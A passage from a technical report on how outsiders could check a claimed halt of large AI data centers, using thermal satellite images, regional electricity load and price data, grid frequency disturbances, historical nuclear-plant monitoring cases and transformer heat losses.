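HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* reports that HotSat-2 launched in March 2026, and SatVu released the satellite's first images in May. HotSat-2 started commercial operations in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). HotSat-3 has since reached orbit, and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) covered its first images in December.

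This history limits the baseline an analyst can build. For a typical site, HotSat images can exist only from the second half of 2023 and from spring 2026 onward, and only if SatVu pointed a satellite there. SatVu eventually wants to offer 20 passes a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, but that depends on a full constellation. Another vendor, Hydrosat (2026), says its announced Osiris constellation will provide daily thermal images.

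Governments may already have better thermal imagery. Zhang and von Hippel noted in 2000 that American KH-12 reconnaissance satellites reportedly carried thermal sensors. If the sensors shared the satellites' main telescope, their resolution could be as good as two metres.

### How a large pixel dilutes heat

A thermal pixel records a blend of everything inside it. If a warm object covers a fraction f of the pixel and has about the same emissivity as its surroundings, the pixel's apparent temperature rises by

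f × (object temperature − surrounding temperature)

For example, a cooling yard of 4,000 square metres would fill 40% of a Landsat pixel, which covers 10,000 square metres. If the yard were 15 degrees warmer than the ground around it, it would raise the pixel's temperature by 0.4 × 15 = 6 degrees. A single bank of chillers covering 120 square metres, also 15 degrees warmer, would fill 1.2% of the pixel and raise its temperature by only 0.18 degrees.

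The table repeats the calculation for HotSat and for NASA's MODIS instruments, whose data researchers have used on a 500-metre grid.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Effect of the 4,000 m² yard | Effect of the 120 m² chiller bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | 500 m | 0.24°C in one pixel | Less than 0.01°C in one pixel |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 6°C in one pixel | 0.18°C in one pixel |
| HotSat | 3.5 m | 15°C across about 330 pixels | 15°C across about 10 pixels |

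The Landsat figure for the yard is the best case because it assumes the whole yard falls within one pixel. If the yard were centred where four pixels meet, each would contain 1,000 square metres of it and warm by 1.5 degrees. An analyst comparing two images should add up the warming across neighbouring pixels, because a small shift in the grid can move heat from one pixel to another.

Zhang and von Hippel used the same reasoning to derive a detection limit. The warm area multiplied by its temperature difference has to exceed the pixel's area multiplied by the smallest temperature difference the sensor can detect. In square metres times degrees, the limit was about 7,000 to 14,000 for Landsat-5, 2,000 to 4,000 for Landsat-7 and 1,600 for ASTER, an American-Japanese sensor. The yard in the example comes to 60,000, well above all three limits. The chiller bank comes to 1,800, which is too low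 for either Landsat and barely enough for ASTER.

In practice, the detection limit is higher because the ground is not uniform. Zhang and von Hippel calculated that a 1.3% difference in emissivity looks like a one-degree difference in temperature. Landsat 8 and 9 have more sensitive detectors than the older satellites, but a signal of 0.18 degrees would still be lost among ordinary variations in roofs, gravel and damp soil. Landsat images might therefore show that a large cooling yard had gone cold, but they could easily miss a change in one bank of chillers serving a small AI service.

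### Why temperature does not give megawatts

It is tempting to convert the warmth of a cooling yard into a figure for the site's power use. The yard in the example shows why this fails. At 15 degrees above surroundings of 27°C, each square metre radiates about 99 watts more than the ground nearby. Over 4,000 square metres that comes to

99 × 4,000 ≈ 400,000 watts, or 0.4 MW

If the site is giving off 100 MW of heat, the extra radiation accounts for 0.4% of it. Moving air carries away nearly all the rest, as warmth or, at sites with cooling towers, mostly as water vapour.

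Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air-cooled equipment at sites around Phoenix blew out air 14 to 25°F (about 8 to 14°C) warmer than the surrounding air. At a rise of 10°C, removing 100 MW of heat takes about 10,000 kilograms of air a second, enough to fill three Olympic swimming pools.

A thermal satellite can barely detect the warm air from cooling equipment. Zhang and von Hippel explain that gases radiate at particular wavelengths, which the same gases higher in the atmosphere absorb. The satellite detects the metal that the air has warmed, such as coils and fan housings. A cooling plume shows up in thermal images only if it contains water droplets, which radiate across a wider range of wavelengths. These plumes are visible even at night and against snow.

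Even a perfect measurement of the exhaust's temperature would leave the load uncertain, because

Heat removed = mass of air per second × heat capacity of air × temperature rise

Suppose the load at the 100 MW site halves and the control system slows the fans enough to halve the airflow. Then 5,000 kilograms of air a second, still warmed by 10 degrees, carries away 50 MW. The coils and housings would look about as warm as before. Their temperature might change by a few degrees, depending on how the pumps and the coolant temperature respond, but weather could easily cause a change of that size.

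If the fans ran at a fixed speed instead, the rise would fall from 10 degrees to 5, and the change might be visible. An analyst would need to know how the site controls its fans, or learn it from a baseline covering periods of high and low load. Sites that switch whole units off give a better clue, because those units cool to the temperature of their surroundings. In a sharp image, the number of warm units may therefore be a better indicator of the load than their temperature.

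Cooling towers are even harder to interpret because evaporation can keep their exhaust close to the outside air temperature. On a hot, dry afternoon, the exhaust can be cooler than the air, so a tower removing 100 MW of heat could look cooler than the car park next to it.

### Enrichment plants and reactors seen from orbit

Zhang and von Hippel studied whether commercial satellites could confirm that states had stopped making material for nuclear weapons, which is much like checking a claimed AI halt. They looked at reactors that produce plutonium and at gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium by pumping a uranium gas through thousands of barriers. The pumping takes so much electricity that some of these plants used as much power as the largest AI sites do now.

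The American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, typically drew about 1,000 MW. Its three main buildings each covered 11 hectares or more, enough to fill several Landsat-5 pixels. In a Landsat-5 image from a morning in March 1994, their roofs stood out from the background. They were much less distinct in an image from February 1991, even though plumes from the cooling towers showed that the plant was running. A stiff wind may have been the reason.

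A data center's roof would probably stand out less than Portsmouth's, even at the same power per square metre. The uranium gas at Portsmouth normally had to stay above 70°C, so the upper floors were very hot, and the hot air left through roof vents. A data hall is far cooler because its cooling system carries the heat to equipment outside. A cold data center roof is therefore weak evidence of a halt, and an analyst should look at the cooling equipment first.

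China's Lanzhou plant is closer in size to a single large data center building. Zhang and von Hippel estimated that it used 86 MW at full capacity, in a building 600 metres long and 60 wide. A Landsat-5 image from February 1989 showed no warmth from the roof. The plant may have been off, since China had stopped making highly enriched uranium there in 1987. But the building was only half as wide as a pixel, so the sensor might have missed it while it was running. Zhang and von Hippel could not tell which explanation was correct. They expected Landsat-7 and ASTER to detect such a plant under most conditions, but had no images to confirm this.

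None of these sensors could detect smaller plants. The centrifuge plant at Kahuta, Pakistan, uses far less electricity, and Zhang and von Hippel estimated that its centrifuges would fit in a building covering 5 to 10% of a Landsat-5 pixel.

Reactors that discharge warm water are much easier to monitor. Landsat-5 recorded the surface temperature of Chernobyl's cooling pond on April 22, 1986, when the reactors were running normally, and again on May 8, after the accident had stopped them. The pond covered roughly 20 square kilometres, or more than a thousand pixels in each image. Few data centers warm anything that large, but the same method might work for one that discharged its heat into a lake or river.

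In *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites*, Bernstein (2001) examined more Landsat-5 images of Portsmouth. He concluded that an observer could very likely tell, in clear weather and for most of the year, that a large diffusion plant was operating. Comparing the roofs of neighbouring buildings might also reveal that one of them had shut down, but his data were too uncertain to settle this. The same comparison could help detect a partial halt at a data center, since identical halls on one campus share the same weather.

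Bernstein considered thermal images too vulnerable to countermeasures to verify anything by themselves. He recommended using them to justify requests for inspections and to reduce the number of inspections needed. A companion report by Zhang and von Hippel, *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, was more optimistic about large plants, but only "in the absence of significant concealment efforts". A state that announces a halt but keeps operating has a strong reason to conceal its activity.

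### Waste heat or new roofs?

Researchers have begun using the same free sensors to observe data centers. In a poster for HAQAST, a NASA program that helps people use satellite data, Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway presented Landsat 8 data from January to June 2022 for the QTS Atlanta 1 data center. The site was visibly warmer than its surroundings. This is encouraging, but a large roof may be warmer whether or not the computers inside are running, and the poster included no comparison with the site's electricity use.

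*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study that got wide press coverage in spring 2026, reported that the land surface at data centers warms by an average of 2.07°C when they start operating. There are good reasons to think that most of this warming came from something other than waste heat. If waste heat did cause it, free satellite data might also reveal when a data center stops.

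Marinoni and colleagues averaged MODIS temperatures from 2004 to 2024 by month on a 500-metre grid and removed seasonal patterns. They started with more than 11,000 data centers and kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas, to reduce the influence of factories, traffic and heated homes. Further cleaning left 6,733 data points. For each site they took the temperature in the months around its opening and subtracted the average of the preceding five years. The increases ranged from 0.3 to 9.1°C. Warming of about 1°C extended 4.5 kilometres from the sites, and some warming reached 10 kilometres.

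The study assumed that waste heat might warm the land, but did not compare data centers with other new buildings, such as warehouses. Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry, noted that the study implicitly attributed the temperature increase to waste heat from cooling systems. Much of the press made this attribution explicit. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Data centers may be forming 'heat islands,' with raised temperatures* that AI infrastructure was "significantly warming surrounding areas".

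The blogger Andy Masley argued that the satellites had mostly measured the buildings themselves rather than heat from the servers. He estimated that roofs and paving are 20 to 35°C hotter than grass on a sunny day. If a tenth of a 500-metre-wide pixel changes from grass to surfaces 20°C hotter, the pixel warms by 2°C even if no servers are running. Data centers tend to be built near other new construction, so roads, substations and other new buildings could produce a similar effect for kilometres around.

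Masley also checked whether there was enough waste heat to warm so much land. The study found warming of about 1.5°C at 1.6 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 8 million square metres, so 100 MW spread over it would supply 12.5 watts per square metre. Keeping the surface 1.5°C warmer takes at least 15 watts per square metre. A 100 MW site would fall short even if all its heat went into the ground, and most of the heat rises or blows away. Masley guessed that 2 to 5% reaches the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05°C.

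This calculation is convincing for the wider area, but it applies less well to the pixel that contains the site, where the servers warm some of the surfaces. The cooling yard in the earlier example would add 0.24°C to that pixel, roughly a tenth of the average increase in the study. Waste heat may therefore be part of the signal at the site, but probably a small part.

Measurements on the ground also suggest that the heat does not travel far. Between June and October 2025, the Arizona State University team drove cars with temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four sites, ranging from a 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus. Downwind air was on average 1.3 to 1.6°F (0.7 to 0.9°C) warmer, and the team could detect the effect up to a third of a mile (about 500 metres) away. The team measured air rather than land temperatures, so the results are not directly comparable, but they make it hard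 to believe that waste heat warms the ground ten kilometres away.

Masley acknowledges a gap in his explanation. The average temperature in the study jumps when the data centers open, but construction should change the ground over many months beforehand. He first suggested that builders add roofs and car parks last, then withdrew the point about roofs after readers who knew more about construction objected. The opening dates may be inaccurate, but that would tend to blur a jump. Waste heat does not explain the jump well either, because operators usually fill a data center with servers over months or years.

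The smallest increase in the study, 0.3°C, is also odd, because it means every site was warmer when it opened than its average for the previous five years. Among thousands of sites, some should have opened in an unusually cool month. Data cleaning may have removed such cases or affected the measured increase in some other way.

Land cover is a better explanation than heat from the cooling yard for most of the warming, though the study cannot separate the two. A claimed halt would make them easier to separate, because the roofs and car parks remain when the servers stop. MODIS would still be unsuitable, because the 0.24°C that the cooling yard contributes is too small to distinguish from the effects of weather.

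### Close-up images of data centers

The best-known thermal satellite image of a data center shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025), which released the image in December 2025, said it captured distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. The image has a resolution of 3.5 metres per pixel, so it could plausibly separate these pieces of equipment.

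SatVu's press release described the activity as "near-real-time", but the image was probably about two years old. SatVu had no working satellite at the time, and Payload confirmed that the image came from HotSat-1. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (2025) concluded that the image most likely dated from 2023. SatVu did not name the site, though Space.com noted that Riot Platforms has a 700 MW mine in Rockdale.

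The release gave no date for the image, no temperatures and no figures for the site's load. Without a date, outsiders cannot look up the weather or the mine's electricity use at the time. A part of the site that SatVu called dormant might have been switched off, but it might also have been empty, or had a metal roof that looked cold because of its emissivity. The image demonstrates resolution well, but outsiders have only SatVu's word that analysts can tell active buildings from inactive ones.

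Bitcoin mines would be good places for a proper test. Many in Texas cut their load at short notice when electricity is scarce, so a satellite could photograph the same equipment at several known levels of power.

SatVu made stronger claims with HotSat-2. Its *First light, real insight* (2026) presented images of an Indian oil refinery "not running at full capacity" and night-time images of an Australian gas plant running at 50%, but did not explain how SatVu reached either judgement. Refineries and gas plants also have furnaces, flares and turbines far hotter than anything in a cooling yard, so the method could work there and still fail at a data center.

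The third image has some outside support. HotSat-2 photographed the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, 2026, and SatVu says the image showed activity there. The Cuban government announced on April 27 that the refinery had restarted. But SatVu didn't publish its interpretation until May 7, so the announcement could have influenced how the company read the image. A prediction published before April 27 would have been much better evidence.

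In late 2025 the energy data company SynMax published thermal drone images of the Stargate site in Abilene. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reported that every heat exchanger at the first two buildings was warm, with a similar temperature pattern across all of them. It called this "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" on Nvidia chips, and said that in general warm heat exchangers mean active computing, while cold ones mean that a building is idle or offline.

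The first half of that rule is too strong. The images are good evidence that both buildings were giving off heat, but this was not in doubt, because the site's developer had already said it was operational. They can't show what the chips were computing. SynMax gave no temperatures, so we also can't tell from the images whether the two 120 MW buildings were near full load or far below it.

Idle servers also warm the coolant, so an analyst who expected a halt to leave the heat exchangers cold might wrongly accuse an operator who had stopped all AI work but left the machines on. Observers could rarely fly a drone over a rival state's data center, so they would have to rely on satellite images, which show less detail. To learn what idling looks like, they would need an image of the same heat exchangers from a night when the servers were on but idle.

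## Grid and utility records of electricity use

Electricity records are in megawatts, so they could show how much power a data center is using, which thermal images can't. A meter at the site's grid connection would show within minutes how far its power use had fallen, but the utility and the site's operator normally keep those readings private. Most records available to outsiders cover a whole region or country, and a single data center is a small part of that total.

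A complete halt at a large site might show up in regional electricity data after a few weeks, if the region is fairly small and little else changes. The most encouraging precedent is from the 1950s, when the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) worked out the power supply of a Soviet uranium plant from a censored photograph, but that plant used a far larger share of its regional grid's power than most data centers do.

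### Who holds the records

The table ranks four kinds of record by how close they come to the site.

| Record | Holder | Time step | Delay | Public in the United States? | Public in China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National and regional statistics | Government agencies | Month or year | Weeks to over a year | Yes | Yes, as monthly totals |
| Load of a balancing area | Grid operator | Hour or less | About an hour | Yes | Apparently not |
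| Local wholesale prices | Market operator | Often five minutes | Minutes | Yes, where such markets exist | Mostly limited to market participants |
| The site's own meter | Utility and site operator | Often 15 minutes or less | Almost none | No | No |

National statistics are nearly useless for checking one site. A halt at a 300 MW data center would save 216 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over 30 days, or about 0.06% of the roughly 380,000 GWh the United States uses in an average month. One site makes up a larger share of a state's total, but state figures are slow to appear. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects monthly data on electricity sales to homes, businesses, industry and transport from a sample of utilities (Federal Register, 2025). EIA (2014) said its monthly state data were delayed by almost two months and complained that they were "reported too late, in too little detail".

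That complaint was part of the agency's case for collecting hourly data from each balancing area, the region in which one grid operator matches supply to demand. The agency's website now gives each area's demand for the previous hour, and forecasts for the current day appear at about 10 a.m. Eastern time (EIA, 2020). Some areas also report demand for smaller zones, according to Catalyst Cooperative's *core_eia930__hourly_subregion_demand*, the documentation for a cleaned copy of the data. All of this data is free to download, including from China.

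The hourly figures miss on-site generation, at data centers and elsewhere. Catalyst Cooperative's *core_eia930__hourly_operations* explains that they count only generators that the grid operator manages or can see. A house that runs on its own rooftop solar panels therefore appears to use less electricity than it does.

Wholesale prices provide more local evidence. In much of the United States, grid operators calculate a separate price for each of thousands of points on the network, and prices at nearby points differ mainly when a power line between them is full. Suppose a district needs 1,100 MW and a line can bring in 1,000 MW at $30 per megawatt-hour. A local power plant has to supply the last 100 MW at $80, which sets the price for the whole district. If a 300 MW data center there shuts down, demand falls to 800 MW, the line can carry all of it, and the price drops to $30. If the district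 had needed only 950 MW to begin with, the price would have stayed at $30. Wind, breakdowns and repairs can also change how full a line is, so a price drop is a reason to look more closely at a site but only weak evidence of a shutdown.

The site's meter readings would be by far the best record of its electricity use, at least if it takes all its power from the grid. A foreign government could get the readings only through espionage or with the help of the utility, the operator or the host government. Two states could agree to exchange readings, but each would need a way to check that the other had not altered them.

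Much less public data is available for China. The National Energy Administration announces national electricity use every month, divided into broad groups such as industry, services and households, and many provinces publish monthly totals. China uses about 10 million GWh a year, so if a data center cut its power use by 300 MW for a whole month, that month's national total would fall by less than 0.03%. In a province that uses 15,000 GWh a month, the total would fall by 1.4%, a drop that mild weather or maintenance at a few steelworks could easily cause.

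China seems to have no public counterpart to the EIA's hourly figures. Provinces with electricity spot markets produce detailed load and price data, but mostly for registered participants. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, hold most of the meter readings. China could therefore check a claimed American halt against public hourly data, while the United States would have to rely more on satellites and intelligence to check a Chinese one.

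### Estimating a site's use in an open country

Even in the United States, researchers generally have to estimate how much electricity a particular data center uses. The largest recent attempt is *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, published in *Nature Sustainability* in 2026. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues started with 675 very large sites from a commercial database, kept the 403 whose floor area they could establish, and checked the sites against satellite images. National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers* (2026) noted that basic information about the energy use of such sites had been largely lacking.

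The study calculated each site's consumption as

Annual electricity use = power capacity × hours in a year × load factor

A site's load factor is its average power draw as a share of its capacity. Guidi and colleagues could not observe it, so they tried four values from 0.48 to 0.70. Their estimate of the total electricity use of all the sites was 68 terawatt-hours (TWh) at a load factor of 0.48, 82 TWh at their central value of 0.58, and 99 TWh at 0.70. For a single 100 MW site, the same range gives an average draw of 48 to 70 MW.

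Within each scenario, the study's formula applies one load factor to every site. This is a reasonable way to estimate a national total, but it can't show whether a particular site has stopped running. A 100 MW data center that had been shut down all year would still be counted as drawing 58 MW. The study also could not separate AI from other computing, because operators do not disclose what each site runs.

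*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates national data center electricity use from equipment shipments and models of how much electricity each device uses. Such an estimate would still count a server that an operator had bought and then switched off, unless the model allowed for it.

US reporting of data center electricity use is improving. In March, EIA (2026) announced pilot surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area. Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out that the pilots were voluntary and asked each company about as few as one of its data centers. On November 27, the EIA proposed an annual survey of every data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, about 1,400 in all. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that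 the agency would publish the results only in aggregate and that the first survey, in 2027, would cover 2026.

Other measures might help analysts locate large loads. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that Congress passed an act on December 1 requiring the EIA to include computing sites in its regular utility survey. It also says that federal regulators have approved a register of customers that use 50 MW or more on the PJM grid in the eastern United States. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT already has detailed answers from data centers, gathered for an audit ordered by the governor. KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT is asking developers for permission to release them, which an operator with something to hide could presumably refuse.

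### Looking for 300 MW in a region's load

Because analysts cannot get the site's own readings, they must check whether the region is using less electricity than it would if the data center were still running AI workloads. They forecast the region's load from the weather, the day of the week and recent trends, then compare the forecast with the load the grid operator reports.

Suppose a 300 MW data center stops completely in a balancing area with an average load of 20,000 MW. The analyst's forecast of daily average load is typically off by 2%, or 400 MW, so the missing 300 MW is three quarters of the usual error. If errors follow a bell curve, load would fall at least 300 MW below the forecast on about 23% of ordinary days, and the analyst would learn very little from the first day's data.

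Averaging over many days helps, because days when the forecast is too high tend to cancel out days when it is too low. If the errors on different days are independent,

Error of the average = error on one day ÷ √(number of days)

After 30 days, the error of the average is 400 ÷ √30, or about 73 MW. The missing 300 MW is 4.1 times that error, a shortfall that chance alone would produce about once in 50,000 tries.

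If the same data center were in a 100 GW area, about the size of PJM's load on a summer morning, a 2% error would be 2,000 MW. Averaging over 30 independent days would reduce the error to 365 MW, which is still more than the data center's entire load. It would take about 710 days of averaging for the load to be four times the error, and a regional grid would change substantially in that time.

| Average load | Forecast error on one day | 300 MW ÷ error after 1 day | After 30 independent days | After 30 days with correlated errors |
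|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GW | 400 MW | 0.75 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 100 GW | 2,000 MW | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The last column drops the assumption that each day's error is independent. If the forecast is too low on Monday because of a heat wave, it will probably be too low on Tuesday as well, so the second day adds less information than the first. A common approximation is

Equivalent independent days ≈ days × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

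where r is the correlation between one day's error and the next. At r = 0.5, 30 days are worth only 10. The result in the 20 GW area falls from 4.1 times the error to 2.4, and the probability that chance would produce it rises to about one in 110. At r = 0.8, 30 days are worth little more than three, and the halt would be hard to tell from a run of mild weather.

Even these figures overstate how well the method works, because they assume that the forecast is right on average. An analyst usually checks this assumption against the weeks before the halt, and those weeks contain errors too. With 30 independent days before the halt and 30 after, the error of the comparison grows by a factor of √2, which reduces 4.1 to 2.9.

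The grid operator's published forecast is also an unreliable baseline. If the data center tells the operator about the halt in advance, the operator will probably lower the forecast, and the actual load will match it, hiding the halt. A forecast fitted to recent load will adjust within days even if the operator isn't told. It is safer to build a separate forecast from data that end before the announcement, then give it only weather and calendar inputs afterward.

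### Changes that averaging cannot remove

Some errors persist for the whole period, so waiting longer doesn't reduce them. Weather causes the most obvious ones. If each extra degree of summer heat adds 2% to load, a forecast that is three quarters of a degree too warm will make load in the 20 GW area appear to drop by 300 MW. Holidays and unexpected events also change how much electricity people use and when, and EIA (2020) cited the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

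Seasonal changes in electricity use make a halt especially hard to detect if it is announced in September or March, when people start to use less air conditioning or heating. Comparing October with the previous October removes most of that effect, but the difference also reflects a year of new customers, more efficient appliances and additional rooftop solar.

New customers may be the hardest problem, because many of them are data centers. In Oregon, data centers went from about 3% of electricity use to about 23% in a decade and accounted for 96% of the growth in sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026). A site in such a region could stop altogether while a new one nearby took up the same 300 MW, leaving the regional load unchanged. A factory closure could cause the opposite mistake, because the drop in regional load could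 be misread as a data center stopping.

A neighbouring region with similar weather and no claimed halt can serve as a comparison. If load falls 300 MW below the forecast in the data center's region but matches the forecast in the neighbouring one, weather is a less likely explanation. Halting a site that had been running steadily would leave nearly the same gap at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., while an error in forecasting air conditioning use would show up mostly in the afternoon.

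A halt is much easier to detect in a smaller zone. In a 5 GW zone with a 3% forecast error, a 300 MW halt is twice the error on the first day. Forecasts for small zones are usually less accurate in percentage terms because variations in use average out over fewer customers, but the single-day error would have to reach 6% to equal a 300 MW halt.

Timing can matter as much as the size of the region. If a site drops its whole load within a minute and the operator publishes load every few minutes, the analyst can compare each reading with the one before it instead of with a prediction for the whole day. Regional load usually changes little between readings, so errors in predicting the day's demand no longer matter much.

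### Sudden losses of load and grid frequency

An abrupt loss of load also raises the grid's frequency, which anyone can measure at a wall socket. Alternating current completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in China, and the large generators on a connected grid all turn in step with this cycle. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the steam, gas or water driving the generators supplies more power than the remaining customers use. The surplus speeds up the generators, and the frequency rises across the whole grid.

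The initial speed of the rise is approximately

Frequency rise per second = normal frequency × lost load ÷ (2 × H × generating capacity running)

H is how many seconds the spinning machines could supply their full rated power using only their rotational energy. For example, losing 1,500 MW of demand from a grid with 400,000 MW of generators running and an H of 4 seconds would raise the frequency by about 0.03 Hz in the first second. Automatic controls then reduce the power going into the turbines, and the frequency settles.

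Data centers in Northern Virginia have repeatedly disconnected from the grid at the same time. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, reviewed the first of the largest losses in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. It traced the event to a lightning arrester that failed on a 230-kilovolt line at about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40% of normal.

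In one incident, about 1,500 MW of data center load dropped off the grid. Many of the sites had controls that switched them to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW disconnected at once and stayed off for hours. The losses were spread over roughly 25 to 30 substations, according to Mughees, Li and colleagues in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Grid frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to return to 60 Hz.

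If the frequency had started at exactly 60 Hz and the response was proportional, a sudden 300 MW halt on the same grid would have raised it by about 0.009 Hz. Grid frequency normally varies by hundredths of a hertz, so the analyst would have to pick out a small, sharp step among larger, slower changes. The step would be easier to see on a smaller grid, such as the one that serves most of Texas.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. After another fault on a 230-kilovolt line, data centers in Virginia dropped 2,970 MW of load, then a further 1,099 MW as the voltage climbed. PJM, the grid operator, put the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, and its total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. A loss of that size would be less than twice the daily error for a 100 GW area in the forecasting example, but it was unmistakable in PJM's own readings because it was sudden.

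Neither event was a halt. NERC found that the data centers in 2024 had disconnected from the grid and moved to batteries and generators to keep their equipment running. An observer watching only the grid would have seen 1,500 MW of data center load disappear, much of it for hours, and could easily have concluded that the sites had stopped work.

A real halt may not show up in the grid's frequency. If an operator reduces the load by 300 MW over an hour, the grid's automatic controls can easily compensate for the change of 5 MW a minute. Frequency readings also can't identify the site by themselves. Several synchronized sensors can narrow down the location because a disturbance reaches the nearest ones first, but in a cluster like northern Virginia's, many data centers would match the estimated location.

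### Testing the method on Texas bitcoin mines

The size of the forecast error and the correlation between days are the weak points in any claim to have detected a halt. An analyst could test estimates of both against events in which a large computing load fell by a known amount, such as the load cuts at Texas bitcoin mines that could also help test thermal images.

The analyst would need the time and size of each cut from the mining company or ERCOT, but someone else should hold back the dates until the analyst has searched the public load data for drops. If there were 40 cuts of about 300 MW and the method found 30 of them, the detection rate would be 75%. The analyst should then run the method on dates when no mine had reduced its load. If it reported a drop on 20 of 200 such dates, the false alarm rate would be 10%. Both rates would already include the effects of correlated errors, weather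 and new customers, so the analyst wouldn't need to estimate those effects separately.

Mines tend to cut their load on very hot or cold days, when regional load is hardest to forecast and other customers may be cutting back too. Part of an apparent 300 MW drop could therefore come from a chemical plant cutting its own load. The cuts often last only hours, so they are a better test of detecting a sudden drop than a month-long halt. Longer shutdowns would better test detection of a long halt, but there are fewer of them.

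Accidental losses of load provide more test cases. Mughees and colleagues list 26 events between January 2023 and September 2025 in which Texas bitcoin mines lost more than 100 MW during voltage disturbances. The losses varied in size, from 17% to 95% of what the mines had been drawing. NERC (2026) has also reviewed how such mines disconnect from the grid and return. However, a fault had already disturbed the grid when these losses happened, so an analyst who found them might have detected the fault rather than the missing load.

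Error rates measured in Texas would not apply to China. Yunnan province might offer a local test, because its aluminium smelters had to cut production during droughts in 2022 and 2023. But an outside analyst would first need detailed records of the province's electricity use.

### The Urals power grid in 1958

The CIA faced a similar lack of data when it tried to estimate how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was making. An enrichment plant's output depended on its electricity use, so its power supply indicated roughly how much it produced. Partly for this reason, CIA officer Henry Lowenhaupt had long wanted aerial photographs of the Urals. The CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* recounts that he backed a plan to fly a bomber over the region and ditch it in the Barents Sea, but the Secretary of State rejected the plan in December 1949.

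Two groups at the agency later tried to estimate the atomic plants' power use from other evidence. Economists estimated the region's total generation, subtracted what ordinary industry and households would use, and attributed the rest to the plants. An analyst checking regional load for signs that a data center has halted does much the same, and faces the same risk that a small error in the regional figures will be larger than the load in question. Charles Reeves, who had managed power flows for Boston's electric utility, worked instead from the lines and generators around each plant. According to Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, managers doubted that either method would ever give reliable results.

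In August 1958 Reeves found a photograph of the Urals grid control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. A diagram on the wall showed the region's power stations, lines and substations, but censors had taped over the names and meters. Reeves recognised one station, a hydroelectric plant near Perm, because a Soviet trade journal had published the layout of its transmission lines. He then traced those lines to neighbouring stations, and checked the number of generators at two other plants against a report by a British delegation that had visited them.

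Reeves took about five months to identify the rest and work out the implications. He estimated that he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from delegations and perhaps 25 local photographs. Cameras on high-altitude balloons had photographed the paths of power lines through the forest. A Soviet book gave one line's length as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway, and it led to the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk rather than the city of Sverdlovsk.

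In April 1959 he put the plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site three months later, and the CIA concluded that his figure was about 10% too high. The CIA's figure was also a remote estimate, since nobody on the American side had seen the plant's meter.

Reeves's problem was easier because the plant was large relative to the region's power supply. According to a 1961 CIA report, the Urals had about 6,500 MW of available capacity, so Reeves's figure of 1,000 MW was roughly 15% of it. The 300 MW data center in a 20 GW area accounts for only 1.5% of the load. Reeves also had to explain why engineers had built so many high-voltage lines to a place with no large city, and the obvious answer was a plant that ran continuously.

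His method, like a count of cooling units, could not have shown that the plant had stopped. The censors had taped over the meters that might have shown this.

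## Substations, power lines and on-site generators

An observer close to a data center can do better than Reeves could, because the transformers and wires that feed it change slightly with the current they carry. A magnetic sensor beside the power line is probably the best way to measure a site's grid supply without access to its meter. But some of the largest AI sites now generate much of their own electricity and could disconnect from the grid and keep computing.

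### Transformers, fans and switches

A large data center usually has a dedicated substation, so the power flowing through it is the site's grid supply. The substation contains transformers, circuit breakers that cut the current when something fails, and disconnect switches that isolate equipment for repairs.

Transformers waste some power as heat in two ways. The alternating voltage keeps magnetising and demagnetising the iron core, which takes a nearly constant amount of power whenever the transformer is connected. The current also heats the copper windings, and this loss grows with the square of the load:

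Total loss = core loss + full-load winding loss × (load ÷ maximum load)²

For example, a transformer that can carry 100 MW might lose 50 kW in its core and, at full load, 300 kW in its windings. Together, these losses would keep its oil 60°C warmer than the air. The table is based on the assumption that this temperature difference is proportional to the total loss.

| Load | Core loss | Winding loss | Total loss | Oil temperature above air |
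|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 50 kW | 300 kW | 350 kW | 60°C |
| 50 MW | 50 kW | 75 kW | 125 kW | 21°C |
| 25 MW | 50 kW | 19 kW | 69 kW | 12°C |
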